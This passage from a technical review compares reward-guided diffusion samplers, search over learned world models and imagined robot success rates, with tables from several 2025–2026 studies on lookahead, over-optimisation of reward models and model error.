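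Diffusion posterior sampling, which scores the denoised mean, pulled samples in the rewarded cluster towards its centre. StitchVM, which evaluates the value network at the current noisy state, put too few samples in the cluster. Adjoint guidance flow (AGF) trains a small network to predict the reward gradient at the end of a single sampling path, and it put many samples where the generator rarely produces any. VaLoP came closest to the target. It used the same flawed network as StitchVM but evaluated it at a less noisy state, so its improvement over StitchVM didn't come from better training data.

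Potaptchik and colleagues ran two tests of Meta Flow Maps, which draw random endpoints in one step. On a mixture of Gaussians, diffusion posterior sampling gave far too many samples to the largest mode, and the new method did better even with only two or four endpoints per step. In the second test, the reward specified a target mix of handwritten digits. Diffusion posterior sampling again produced too many of the most common digit, while the Meta Flow Map's proportions approached the target as the number of endpoints grew. The best way to turn endpoints into a gradient differed between the tests. With 128 endpoints on the Gaussian mixture, the estimator that needs only reward values ended at a distance of 0.29 from the target, compared with 0.51 for the one that differentiates the reward. On the digits, differentiating the reward worked much better.

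Sabour and colleagues tested lookaheads in a sampler that uses weights to correct its steering. Their generator produced points on a ring, and the reward steered them towards a zigzag. When the weights become too unequal, the sampler resamples, discarding low-weight samples and duplicating high-weight ones. With the denoised mean as lookahead, it resampled more than 150 times in 500 steps, and the 10,000 samples collapsed into blobs. With a flow map, which predicts where the current path will end, it resampled six times and reproduced the zigzag.

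### Reward gains on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Kim tested the estimators on a large text-to-image model, the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), by measuring the effect of a single guided step. The reward was HPSv2, a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Kim took 16 noisy images from each of four noise ranges, nudged each one along an estimator's gradient and in the opposite direction, and completed both versions eight times with the same random noise.

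Steps from diffusion posterior sampling and StitchVM raised HPSv2 less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. This fits the prediction that their errors grow with noise but doesn't prove it, because even a perfect step may raise the score less at high noise, where much of the image is still undetermined. Comparing methods at the same noise level is more informative. VaLoP matched StitchVM at low noise and gained most at intermediate noise.

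Kim then generated complete images for 200 prompts with lookahead ratios ρ from 1 (the current state) to 0 (the denoised mean). The sampler did not steer towards PickScore or ImageReward, two more networks trained on human preferences.

| Lookahead ratio ρ | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.287 | 22.69 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.358 | 23.28 | 1.322 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 23.79 | 1.386 |
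| 0.6 | 0.382 | 23.79 | 1.339 |
| 0.4 | 0.369 | 23.60 | 1.267 |
| 0.2 | 0.359 | 23.41 | 1.217 |
| 0 | 0.352 | 23.30 | 1.193 |

Every setting used one image per prompt, the same steering strength and the same rule for the length of each push, so neither search nor stronger steering explains the peak. Most of the gain depends on the Jacobian term. Without it, a ratio of 0.6 gave an HPSv2 score of only 0.365.

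Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. VaLoP takes 30 seconds per image and StitchVM takes 18, but VaLoP-Fast, which replaces the Jacobian calculation with a small trained network, takes 15 and scored 0.378 at the strength used in the table. These tests are good evidence that a better gradient direction raises the reward on a large model.

### When the target reward misleads

Stronger steering eventually stops helping. In a test on smaller images, Kim doubled StitchVM's strength from 400 to 800. HPSv2 stayed at 0.417, but ImageReward fell from 1.408 to 1.265, and the scores for aesthetics and prompt match also fell. The pattern was milder for VaLoP, where raising the strength from 150 to 400 increased HPSv2 from 0.428 to 0.437 but reduced ImageReward from 1.526 to 1.438. Even at its lowest strength, VaLoP beat every StitchVM setting on all five scores, so its advantage in this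 test doesn't depend on how the strengths were matched.

The clearest signs of over-optimisation come from steering image generators towards higher scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text. GenEval, a separate benchmark, uses an object detector to check whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| SD3.5-Medium, steered towards CLIP | CLIP (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
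|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 28.80 | 0.286 | 0.987 | 0.694 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 34.27 | 0.254 | 0.622 | 0.633 |
| StitchVM | 34.42 | 0.248 | 0.688 | 0.625 |
| VaLoP | 35.98 | 0.266 | 0.942 | 0.725 |

CLIP and GenEval are both meant to measure how well a picture matches its prompt. Diffusion posterior sampling and StitchVM raised CLIP scores by more than five points but lowered GenEval scores. Much of their CLIP gain evidently came from exploiting errors in the CLIP score rather than from matching the prompts better. VaLoP raised both scores, but its pictures still scored lower than unguided ones on HPSv2 and ImageReward.

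A lower score on another reward does not by itself show that the sampler missed the tilted distribution. If pictures that match their prompts closely tend to be less attractive, a perfect sampler steered towards high CLIP scores would also produce less attractive pictures. A higher score on another reward does not show that the sampler reached the tilted distribution either, because HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward all imitate human preferences and may share the same errors. Kim's main image comparisons use these networks and GenEval, with no new human ratings and no measure of variety. They therefore show a better trade-off between automatic scores, which is weaker evidence than the match to a known distribution in the two-dimensional test.

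### Steering robot actions

Kim also applied VaLoP to robot policies that use camera images and a written instruction to generate a short sequence of actions by removing noise. A critic trained separately for each task scored the actions, and its gradient steered the sampling. Success was measured by whether the robot completed its task in the simulator, so actions that the critic scored highly but that did not complete the task counted as failures.

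The tests used a small policy, SmolVLA, on 30 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and a larger one, π0.5, on 18 tasks from RoboCasa, with 50 attempts at each task. For every gradient method, Kim tried several steering strengths and reported the one with the highest success rate on those same attempts. This selection biases the comparison toward the guided methods, because the unguided policy had no strength to tune. The table therefore also shows the guided methods' average success over all strengths, calculated from Kim's full results. QDPS and QGF both score the denoised action, but QGF leaves out the policy's Jacobian.

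| Success (%) | LIBERO, best strength | LIBERO, average | RoboCasa, best strength | RoboCasa, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 61.4 | 61.4 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| QDPS | 65.3 | 63.4 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| QGF | 65.7 | 63.8 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| AGF | 65.7 | 63.7 | 45.9 | 44.5 |
| VaLoP | 66.3 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 45.4 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 67.0 | 64.1 | 47.4 | 46.2 |

On LIBERO, all the gradient methods beat the unguided policy by two or three points on average, so steering probably helps. The choice of method matters much less, because the averages for the five methods are within one point of each other, while the sampling error of a single success rate over 1,500 attempts is about 1.2 points. On RoboCasa, most of the improvement disappears in the averages.

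Removing parts of VaLoP gave similar results. Kim compared the full method with a version without lookahead and a version without the Jacobian term on three groups of LIBERO tasks. The full method had a higher success rate in all six comparisons, but only one difference was statistically significant. So the image tests support the lookahead much more strongly than the robot tests do.

### Better value estimates or more search

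When a method generates many candidates, it is harder to tell what caused a gain. Sabour and colleagues changed the lookahead within the same search algorithm, which helps separate the causes. For the reward, they asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, whether the prompt was a correct caption for the picture, and measured its preference for "yes" over "no". A different, larger vision-language model then scored the results on UniGenBench++, a set of 600 prompts.

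| Method | UniGenBench++ score | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev], no search | 61.78 | 180 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], best-of-N | 73.75 | 11,520 |
| Guided search, denoised mean | 72.90 | 11,520 |
| Guided search, one-step flow map | 74.86 | 3,840 |
| Guided search, two-step flow map | 75.55 | 6,720 |

Best-of-N sampling generates many images and keeps those with the highest reward. With 256 candidates, it raised the score by 12 points without any steering. The best guided search added less than two more, so most of the improvement over the original generator came from having many candidates to choose from. Better lookahead mainly reduced the computation the search needed, since the one-step flow map beat best-of-N with a third as many network evaluations. Reward gradients at the denoised mean gave no benefit over best-of-N.

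On GenEval, Sabour and colleagues also compared two lookaheads with equal computation, and the quality of the lookahead made a difference. Guided search scored 0.79 with a four-step flow map and 0.75 with a four-step diffusion sampler, each using 1,400 evaluations.

The choice of lookahead can matter more when the generator almost never produces images that score well on the reward, because best-of-N then has no good candidates. In one test, the reward required part of the picture to be black, with all the content in the rest. Guidance through the denoised mean darkened that part but often left objects in it, while guidance through the flow map moved the whole scene out of it. These results are selected examples, not success rates. Sabour and colleagues also warn that the search can exploit loopholes in the questions given to the vision-language model, so they had to word them in detail.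 For example, the question for UniGenBench++ included an instruction to answer "no" if the image was blurry.

Holderrieth and colleagues used Diamond Maps with a reward that combined HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP. They evaluated the images with GenEval, which the sampler did not use for steering. On a distilled version of FLUX, the GenEval score for Diamond Maps rose to 0.785 with 64 random endpoints at each guided step. Best-of-64 reached 0.748, and flow-map guidance peaked at 0.737, then declined as they added steps.

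The paper attributes the gain from extra endpoints to a more accurate estimate of the steering gradient. But its method also returns the highest-reward image among all the endpoints it generates. With ten guided steps and 64 endpoints per step, it can choose from 640 images, many of them closely related, while best-of-64 chooses from 64. It uses about 1,300 network evaluations, compared with 1,600 for best-of-64. All the methods used the same selection rule but had different numbers of candidates, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better gradients from that of more search.

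The flow-map baseline also used far less computation, because Holderrieth and colleagues gave it more steps but not more samples. They argue that extra samples would help Diamond Maps equally. Still, Sabour and colleagues' own version scored 0.79 on the same benchmark with many samples, but it used a different distilled model with a higher starting score.

Results on SANA-Sprint, a fast generator that predicts the finished image directly, also suggest that more accurate averaging is only part of the explanation. Diamond Maps raised SANA-Sprint's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.83 in 10 seconds per image, while best-of-N reached 0.79 in 15 seconds. But four endpoints per step gave the best balance of quality and compute, and adding more helped much less than it had on FLUX.

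Potaptchik and colleagues steered an ImageNet generator towards high-quality photographs of a tabby cat and averaged the reward over 128 images for each method. Steering with one random endpoint per step scored higher than choosing the best of 1,000 unguided images on all three rewards they tested, and it used less than a hundredth as many network evaluations.

Search cannot explain this result, but the result is not evidence that the soft value was accurate either. In the Gaussian example of Dandapanthula and Boffi, steering with a single endpoint overshot the tilted distribution, and a sampler that steers too hard will often get the highest reward. Potaptchik and colleagues also scored the images with reward models they had not steered towards, and found no decline. Images steered with HPSv2 beat the best of 1,000 on PickScore, and images steered with PickScore beat the best of 1,000 on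 HPSv2. Crude exploitation of one reward model is therefore unlikely, but these checks do not show whether the cats were as varied as the tilted distribution requires.

### Variety lost in distillation

A sampler can lose variety without its reward falling. Sabour and colleagues found that best-of-N with FLUX.1 [schnell] had the highest overall score on UniGenBench++, though they suspect that this distilled generator trades variety for quality. If they are right, the benchmark hardly penalises the loss of variety, since it measures only whether each image fits its prompt. They expect the same generator to fail when the reward requires something outside its usual range.

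A planner that generates less varied paths can miss a suitable one. *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) distilled a diffusion model that plans a car's path into a student that needs only two steps. The student generates a path, adds fresh noise and denoises it again. It does this from several random starts, and a critic picks the best result. The complete system takes 18 milliseconds per decision instead of 101.

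In tests, the second step was needed to get valid candidates that covered different manoeuvres. Choosing a candidate at random did not produce the benefit, so the gain depended on the critic's ranking. The two parts rely on each other, because if every candidate passes an obstacle on the left, even a perfect critic cannot choose one that passes on the right.

Reddy and colleagues found that the distillation method also mattered in navigation problems with several possible routes. Under reward guidance, students trained on separate noise levels kept the different routes, while students trained in continuous time collapsed. Reward guidance can therefore remove modes during training, as well as favour some modes during sampling.

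Common quality measures can miss such losses. To test their one-step sampler, Potaptchik and colleagues added noise to 50,000 images, drew one possible ending for each, and compared the whole set with real images. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of two image sets differ. A perfect deterministic flow map would do very well on this test even though it gives only one ending for each noisy image, because its endings have the right distribution across the whole set.

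Their other test comes closer to measuring the value error. They estimated the soft value for noisy pictures of tabby cats from 200 full simulations of 200 steps each, and again from 200 samples of the fast sampler. The fast sampler's estimates correlated better with the full-simulation estimates than those of a conventional multi-step sampler did with the same amount of compute.

But an error that is the same for every picture does not change the correlation. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of a reward of 4, omitting the good ending lowers the soft value by 1.30. If the fast sampler dropped such an ending for every cat, the correlation could still be perfect. A uniform error would not affect steering either, but dropped endings do distort it when their probability differs between the noisy states the sampler is choosing between. The correlation might barely fall in that case, because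 the cat pictures also differ in overall appeal.

The experiments with Meta Flow Maps, Diamond Maps and flow-map search do not isolate the value error caused by missing modes. Researchers could measure this error by running the fast and slow samplers many times from the same noisy image, identifying the outcomes that only the slow sampler reaches, and calculating how much those outcomes add to the soft value. Repeating this for slightly different noisy images would show how much the missing outcomes change the steering direction.

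## Planners that search inside learned world models

When a planner fails at a simulated robot task, researchers can rerun it with the simulator in place of the learned model, as Sims and colleagues did with their offline agents. If success rises, errors in the learned model caused the earlier failures. If it stays low, either the search missed the good plans or the score ranked bad plans above them.

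One can separate these two cases by comparing the chosen plan's score with that of a plan known to work. If the working plan scores better, the search failed to find it, and more candidates or a better optimiser should help. If the chosen plan scores better, a stronger search will only choose it more reliably, so the model or the score has to be fixed.

### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object to a target. A fixed, pretrained vision network encodes each camera image, and a much smaller network predicts the next code from an action. The planner searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples 100 action sequences, keeps the ten with the best scores, samples new sequences around those, and stops after three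 rounds. A sequence's score is the smallest distance between any of its predicted codes and the code of an image of the finished task.

An expert controller needs 16 to 53 steps for these tasks. The table shows how often the planner succeeded over 320 episodes per setting.

| | Five-step rollouts | Thirty-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imagination | 23% | 36% |
| Replanning from a new image after every step | 30% | 52% |

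In pure imagination, the planner receives only the first camera image and then plans from its own predictions. Thirty-step rollouts take six times as much computation, but that explains only a small part of the gain. With 17 candidates instead of 100, which equalizes the computation, the replanning planner still succeeded 47% of the time.

Longer rollouts helped because five steps were too few to tell the candidates apart. If the goal is thirty steps away, every five-step rollout ends far from it. On one task, the best random candidate came 40% closer to the target than the average candidate when the target was five steps ahead, but only 3% closer when it was twenty steps ahead. Some good actions also increase the distance at first, such as moving the gripper into position before a grasp. In a drawer-closing task with the target twenty steps ahead, about three quarters of random sequences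 scored better than the expert's actions over five-step rollouts, but all of them scored worse over twenty-step rollouts.

The simulator has the same problem. Alrasheed and colleagues gave the planner intermediate targets from an expert's solution and kept the rollouts at five steps. With the simulator as its model, the planner succeeded 92% of the time when the targets were five steps ahead and 41% when they were twenty. With the learned model, the figures were 76% and 40%, so perfect prediction would have raised success on the distant targets by only one percentage point.

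They then lengthened the rollouts on eight of the tasks, with targets twenty steps ahead.

| Rollouts | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 17% | 4% |
| Twenty steps, same total computation | 29% | 46% |
| Twenty steps, same number of candidates | 37% | 55% |

With five-step rollouts, the planner using the learned model did better than the one using the simulator. This is possible because the first scored rollouts by distance between latent codes and the second by distance between physical positions. The gaps in the table are therefore only a rough measure of model error. But exact dynamics helped only once rollouts were long enough to reach the target.

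These results are consistent with the theoretical case for short horizons, which treats ignoring distant rewards as a drawback. The five-step planner left out most of what determined success here. MBPO's short rollouts end with a critic's estimate, but these planners use only a distance instead. Similarly, the safe horizon limits how badly a model can reverse preferences, but a search within it may still fail to identify a good plan.

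Longer rollouts did not help on every task. In pure imagination, they lowered success at closing a door from 85% to 35%. When the goal picture came from another episode, where the objects could be in different positions, thirty-step rollouts raised overall success only from 25% to 32% and lowered it on five of the sixteen tasks.

A larger search did not help on the tasks where the planner always failed. On three of these tasks, it succeeded in none of 60 episodes, even with ten times as many candidates. Search size did matter for opening a drawer, where success fell from 100% to 75% when the rollouts grew to twenty steps and the number of candidates fell to a quarter. Restoring the full number of candidates returned success to 100%.

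The planner did well when it had only a few plausible plans to choose from. On seven tasks, a separate robot policy proposed eight plans at each step, and the learned model scored them against nearby targets. This method achieved 82% of the gain from choosing with the simulator. Ranking plans is harder in a free search because later rounds compare many similar plans. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the random alternatives with moderate variations on the expert's actions, about 12% outscored the expert over twenty-step rollouts, and 25% did when the variations were smaller.

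### Exact models with misleading distances

A model can predict every latent code correctly and still give the planner a useless distance. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove this by changing the coordinates of the latent space. Let $E$ be an encoder and $h$ a predictor that makes no errors, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix. Then

$$E_A(s)=A\,E(s),\qquad h_A(z,a)=A\,h(A^{-1}z,a)$$

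is also free of errors, because the new predictor converts a code to the old coordinates, predicts, and converts the result back. The distances, however, can change. Suppose that one goal's code differs from the present code by (1, 0) and another's by (0, 1), so both are equally far away. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold makes the first goal ten times as far as the second, and stretching the second coordinate does the opposite. A planner that picks the nearer goal would choose differently in the two models, though both predict perfectly.

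To measure the practical effect, Sommer and Schilling trained a critic on recorded data to estimate the number of steps to a goal. They compared it with latent distance on two latent world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, keeping the world model and the CEM search the same in each comparison. In the TwoRoom task, an agent has to go through a doorway, so a point just behind the wall may look close but be many steps away. In Reacher, a two-link arm has to reach a given pose, and in Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a goal position.

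| Task and distance to goal | World model | Success with latent distance | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | PLDM | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Cube, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 58.0% | 77.7% |
| Cube, 100 steps | PLDM | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| Reacher, 25 steps | LeWorldModel | 98.7% | 88.0% |

With LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, only the score changed, so most of the failures came from the score. In Reacher, the latent distance already guided planning well, and the critic made the plans worse.

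In the same experiments, Sommer and Schilling also tested a different search method, RP1, a network trained to improve a plan repeatedly using the critic's score and its gradient. With the same critic, RP1 succeeded 99.3% of the time in the first TwoRoom setting and 94.0% in the second, although it simulated only 9 rollouts per decision, compared with CEM's 9,000. CEM may have missed the best plans or found plans whose scores were too high. RP1 keeps every action within 2.5 standard deviations of the recorded average, which may have protected it from such plans. Comparing the predicted scores of both planners' plans would show which explanation is right.

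### A score at the wrong time step

Model predictive control can fail if it scores an $H$-step plan by its predicted final state but carries out only the first $K$ steps before replanning. Suppose the goal is five steps away, $H$ is 25 and $K$ is 5. A plan that waits for twenty steps and then moves to the goal scores as well as one that moves there at once and stays. The controller may therefore wait for five steps, replan, and wait again, never reaching the time step on which the score was based.

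Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that such scoring can make a usable model look bad. When they scored the predicted state at step $K$ instead, planning recovered in TwoRoom and Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Adding up costs along the whole rollout fixed much of the problem on a broader set of standard tasks.

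Scoring a plan early works if good actions bring the agent steadily closer to the goal, but it penalises necessary detours. In Vesessook and Yang's version of TwoRoom, where the agent must detour through a distant door, planning with the best score based on a single latent cost or value succeeded only 26.5% of the time. Planners that used waypoints, with a local controller to reach each one, succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. Simple nearest-neighbour retrieval was also a strong baseline, so the task may not need elaborate planning once the agent has a way to find the door. Alrasheed and colleagues also had their best results with nearby targets, though their targets came from an expert's solution to the same episode.

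### Grasps that succeed only in the model

Sommer and Schilling also found a clear case of model error among RP1's failures on Cube. With LeWorldModel, the gripper sometimes missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway.

Better search can't fix an error in the model. Suppose a careful grasp would bring a cube to within two centimetres of the goal, while a careless grasp would miss the cube. If the model wrongly predicts that the careless grasp would carry the cube exactly to the goal, the careless plan gets the better score. A weak search might overlook that plan, but a perfect search would choose it every time. A better scoring function wouldn't help either, since the predicted final state shows the cube at the goal, so the model has to learn that the careless grasp misses.

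They therefore let the trained planners act in the simulator and recorded 3,600 episodes, including the failures. They retrained the world model on an equal mix of these and the original expert data, then retrained the planner. The table shows the results for goals 25 steps away. An arm that did nothing succeeded in 56% of these episodes, so Sommer and Schilling also rescaled the success rates so that doing nothing scores 0 and always succeeding scores 100.

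| World model | Success before | Success after | Rescaled before | Rescaled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

The remaining failures fell by about a third with LeWorldModel and by more than half with PLDM. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds and kept the one that did better on separate validation episodes. PLDM's validation success rose from 83% after the first round to 90% after the second, while LeWorldModel did not improve after the second.

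There were far fewer false grasps with LeWorldModel after retraining, which supports the proposed explanation. But the model had also received more data, and the planner was new. Comparing this result with retraining on the same number of extra episodes from random behaviour would show how much of the gain came from using the planner's own failures.

### Training on the optimiser's plans

Gradient-based planners adjust a whole sequence of actions at once by following the gradient of the score through the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this often works badly. The model learns from expert behaviour, but the optimiser tries actions that no expert would take. The score can also have many poor local optima and flat regions, where gradient descent gets stuck even if the model is accurate.

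They tested the first explanation on Push-T by measuring one-step prediction error along expert and planned trajectories. The original model was less accurate on the planned ones. They then tried two ways of retraining it.

Online training resembles the repair of the false grasps. The planner produces a sequence of actions, the simulator shows where those actions really lead, and the model trains on the result. Adversarial training doesn't need a simulator. It takes a recorded transition from code $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$ under action $a_t$ and looks for small changes that make the prediction as bad as possible:

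$$\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\left\|f(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

The model $f$ then learns to predict the original $z_{t+1}$ from the altered inputs. The altered action would usually lead to a slightly different state, so this training makes the model smoother but somewhat less exact. Both methods reversed the error gap on Push-T, making the model more accurate on planned trajectories than on expert ones.

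The next table gives success rates with replanning. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. In PointMaze and Wall, the agent must get around obstacles.

| Planner and model | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, original model | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Adam, online training | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Adam, adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| CEM, original model | 92% | 90% | 82% |
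| CEM, online training | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| CEM, adversarial training | 92% | 98% | 94% |

On Push-T, the original model was good enough for CEM to succeed 92% of the time, so Adam's lower success suggests weak search. Online training removed the error gap on this task but didn't raise success with either planner, so lowering prediction error on planned trajectories was not enough. Adversarial training raised Adam's success to CEM's level, probably in part because it smoothed the score. Parthasarathy and colleagues plotted the score around one solution and found a broader, smoother basin after this training.

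Online training sometimes made planning less successful. When the planner could not replan, online training lowered CEM's success rate in PointMaze from 90% to 62% and Adam's from 24% to 14%. With adversarial training, CEM's success rate was 88% and Adam's rose to 70%.

An optimiser can exploit a model even more directly if it can adjust the predicted states as well as the actions. *GRASP* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues) describes planners that treat the intermediate states as free variables and penalise departures from the model's predictions. Such a planner can nudge a state in a direction the training data doesn't cover until the model predicts that the goal is one step away. GRASP blocks gradients through the model's state input and keeps those through the actions, which have fewer dimensions and are better covered by the training data.

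| Push-T planning horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 60 steps | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 80 steps | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

At 60 steps, a better search recovered some of the lost success. The decline shared by all three planners is harder to explain, because a longer horizon gives model errors more time to build up and also requires the search to choose more actions. Running the same planners in the simulator would separate the two effects.

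### Repairing a model with judgments of realism

Retraining on failures requires acting in the environment, which can be expensive or dangerous. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose asking people which of two imagined transitions looks more realistic. People who can't drive a robot can still make this judgment, for example by noticing that the robot has passed through a wall.

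The method turns these answers into training data for the world model. Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a short sequence $\sigma$. The model's implied probability of preferring $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is

$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

For a single step, the predicted probability that one transition is preferred to another is the first transition's probability divided by the sum of both. If the model gives 0.6 to walking through a wall and 0.3 to stopping in front of it, the predicted probability that stopping is preferred is one third. Training on a person's preference for stopping raises that figure. People have to judge how realistic the transitions are, not how successful, because the path through the wall may well reach the goal sooner.

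RENEW concentrates its questions on states where an ensemble of models disagrees. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes, starting with models each trained on 500 transitions. With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of transitions predicted correctly in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while spreading the questions evenly over the states raised it to 93.2%. In 20-by-20 mazes, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with RENEW and to 93.2% with evenly spread questions.

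A computer that knew the correct transitions supplied the labels, so the tests don't show how well the method handles human mistakes. Preferences are also a slow way to train a model from scratch. Without active choice of questions, a new model needed about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. The method chooses questions based on disagreement between models, so it may select few about an error they all share.

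Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and disagreement, but not whether a planner did better with the repaired model. At 97.2% accuracy, about one transition in 36 is still wrong, and a single false gap in a wall may be enough to make a planner choose an impossible route. A further experiment could have a planner search the model before and after the repair, then carry out its plans in the real maze to test whether they still rely on the remaining errors.

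### When predicted and achieved returns agree

Searching a learned model doesn't always inflate return forecasts. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted with achieved returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum. Their planner was part of Dreamer, an agent that learns a latent world model from camera images. It planned 15 steps ahead with no penalty for uncertainty. Over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, the average difference between predicted and achieved return was small. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and replanning at every step limited model errors.

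This is counter-evidence, but it covers only one task, and overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average difference. The search was also limited. The planner took five plans close to the agent's own policy and improved each with a single gradient step, while PlaNet, an earlier planner in the same comparison, evaluated 10,000 plans per decision. A search that stays near familiar behaviour is less likely to find the model's mistakes.

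The agent forecast accurately but still performed poorly on this task, with an average return of 147 out of a possible 1,000, slightly above the 134 that Dreamer scored without the planner. The check also could not detect a better plan if the model had underrated it.

Spieler and Behnke studied critic errors on Dog Run, where a simulated dog has to run. The critic of TD-MPC2, another agent that plans in a latent model, overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end. In BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the policy acted alone, −0.66 with a sampling planner and −0.59 with Dream-MPC. The weaker correlations with planning fit their suggestion that replanning corrects some mistakes, but they don't show how much of the lost return the critic caused.

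Spieler and Behnke varied the planning horizon and the number of gradient steps in trained BMPC agents. In some environments, a longer horizon or more gradient steps lowered the return. They suspect that model inaccuracy is the cause, especially at horizons beyond the three steps used in training. Repeating the test with the simulator's dynamics in place of the learned model, while keeping the same critic, would show whether the model was responsible.

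## Imagined success rates compared with executed ones

A policy can be tested inside a world model instead of on a robot, with the share of imagined attempts that succeed used to estimate its success rate. Researchers can check the estimate by running the same policy, or the same recorded actions, in a simulator or on a real robot. Several such checks found models that predict success for attempts that fail when executed, and a few found models that underestimate the success rate.

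### Models that barely distinguish failure from success

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took recordings of successful robot tasks and changed the actions from some point on, for example by weakening the grip or opening the gripper too early. They executed every changed sequence to check whether it failed, then paired each failure with the original sequence, which had succeeded from the same start.

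One of the models they tested, Cosmos Policy, predicts future images and a value that should be higher when the task is going to succeed. For $N$ pairs with situation $x_i$, successful actions $a_i^+$ and failing actions $a_i^-$, the success-failure gap is

$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[V(x_i,a_i^+)-V(x_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

On 484 failures from the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the model assigned an average value of 0.603 to the successful actions and 0.601 to the failing ones. It assigned values above 0.5 to 79% of the failures, a share that Xu and colleagues use to measure optimism.

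A model is failure-insensitive if its predictions do not distinguish successes from failures, which can happen even when the model is not optimistic. On another group of tasks, LIBERO-10, the same model assigned values above 0.5 to only 2.5% of failures. But it also assigned values of 0.5 or lower to 99.7% of successes, so a low value did not indicate that an action would fail.

Ctrl-World, another model in the study, predicts only video, so the researchers compared its final predicted images with recorded images of the success and the failure. After the model was trained further on successful demonstrations from a real robot arm, its predictions for 65 of 71 failed attempts at moving a cup were closer to the success than to the failure.

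### Why success-heavy data hide failure

Demonstrations rarely include two different actions in the same situation. Suppose the recorded action is always $a=\pi(x)$. Then for any predictor $f(x,a)$, the function $h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$ does not depend on the action but fits the data as well as $f$ does. If nearly all the recordings end in success, a model can fit them well by predicting success every time.

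Pairing a success with a failure from the same situation removes this shortcut. A predictor that ignores the action must give both attempts the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50%, which gives a logarithmic loss of $2\log 2$, or 1.39, per pair. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. As Xu and colleagues note, the proof shows only that success-heavy data allow a model to ignore actions. A trained network may still learn about untried actions from similar situations.

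Experiments with different training data support the explanation. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot play without supervision. A vision-language model suggested tasks and a general-purpose policy attempted them, with many slips and missed grasps. The researchers then trained one video model on six hours of this play and another on six hours of human demonstrations. They measured error as visual difference from the real video. On missed grasps, the error was 0.066 for the model trained on play and 0.080 for the model trained on demonstrations. On successful attempts, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.082 and 0.084. The play data also contained more varied contact, so the failures may not account for the whole gain.

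Adding failures to the training data does not always help. The official LIBERO data already included 300 failed runs among 2,000 recordings. When Xu and colleagues trained on those failures more often, Cosmos Policy still gave 78% of the test failures a value above 0.5.

### Lower optimism without better discrimination

Their repair method, CureWM, keeps the model's design and training loss and changes only the data. For LIBERO, it added 242 executed failures and 580 sequences that still succeeded after being changed. The table compares this data with other training data. The shorter runs used the same number of failures per task from each source and the same successful sequences.

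| Added training data | Failures valued above 0.5 | Mean value of failures | Mean value of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 0.602 | 0.605 | 0.003 |
| CureWM | 30.2% | 0.300 | 0.582 | 0.282 |
| Shorter run, policy's own failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Shorter run, changed demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

CureWM lowered the value of failures much more than the value of successes. Training on the policy's own failures also reduced optimism, by 12 points, but mostly by lowering every value. Those failures diverged from the successful runs at the first action, while a changed demonstration matches the original up to the change. This may explain why the changed demonstrations worked better, although the two sets also contained different kinds of failure.

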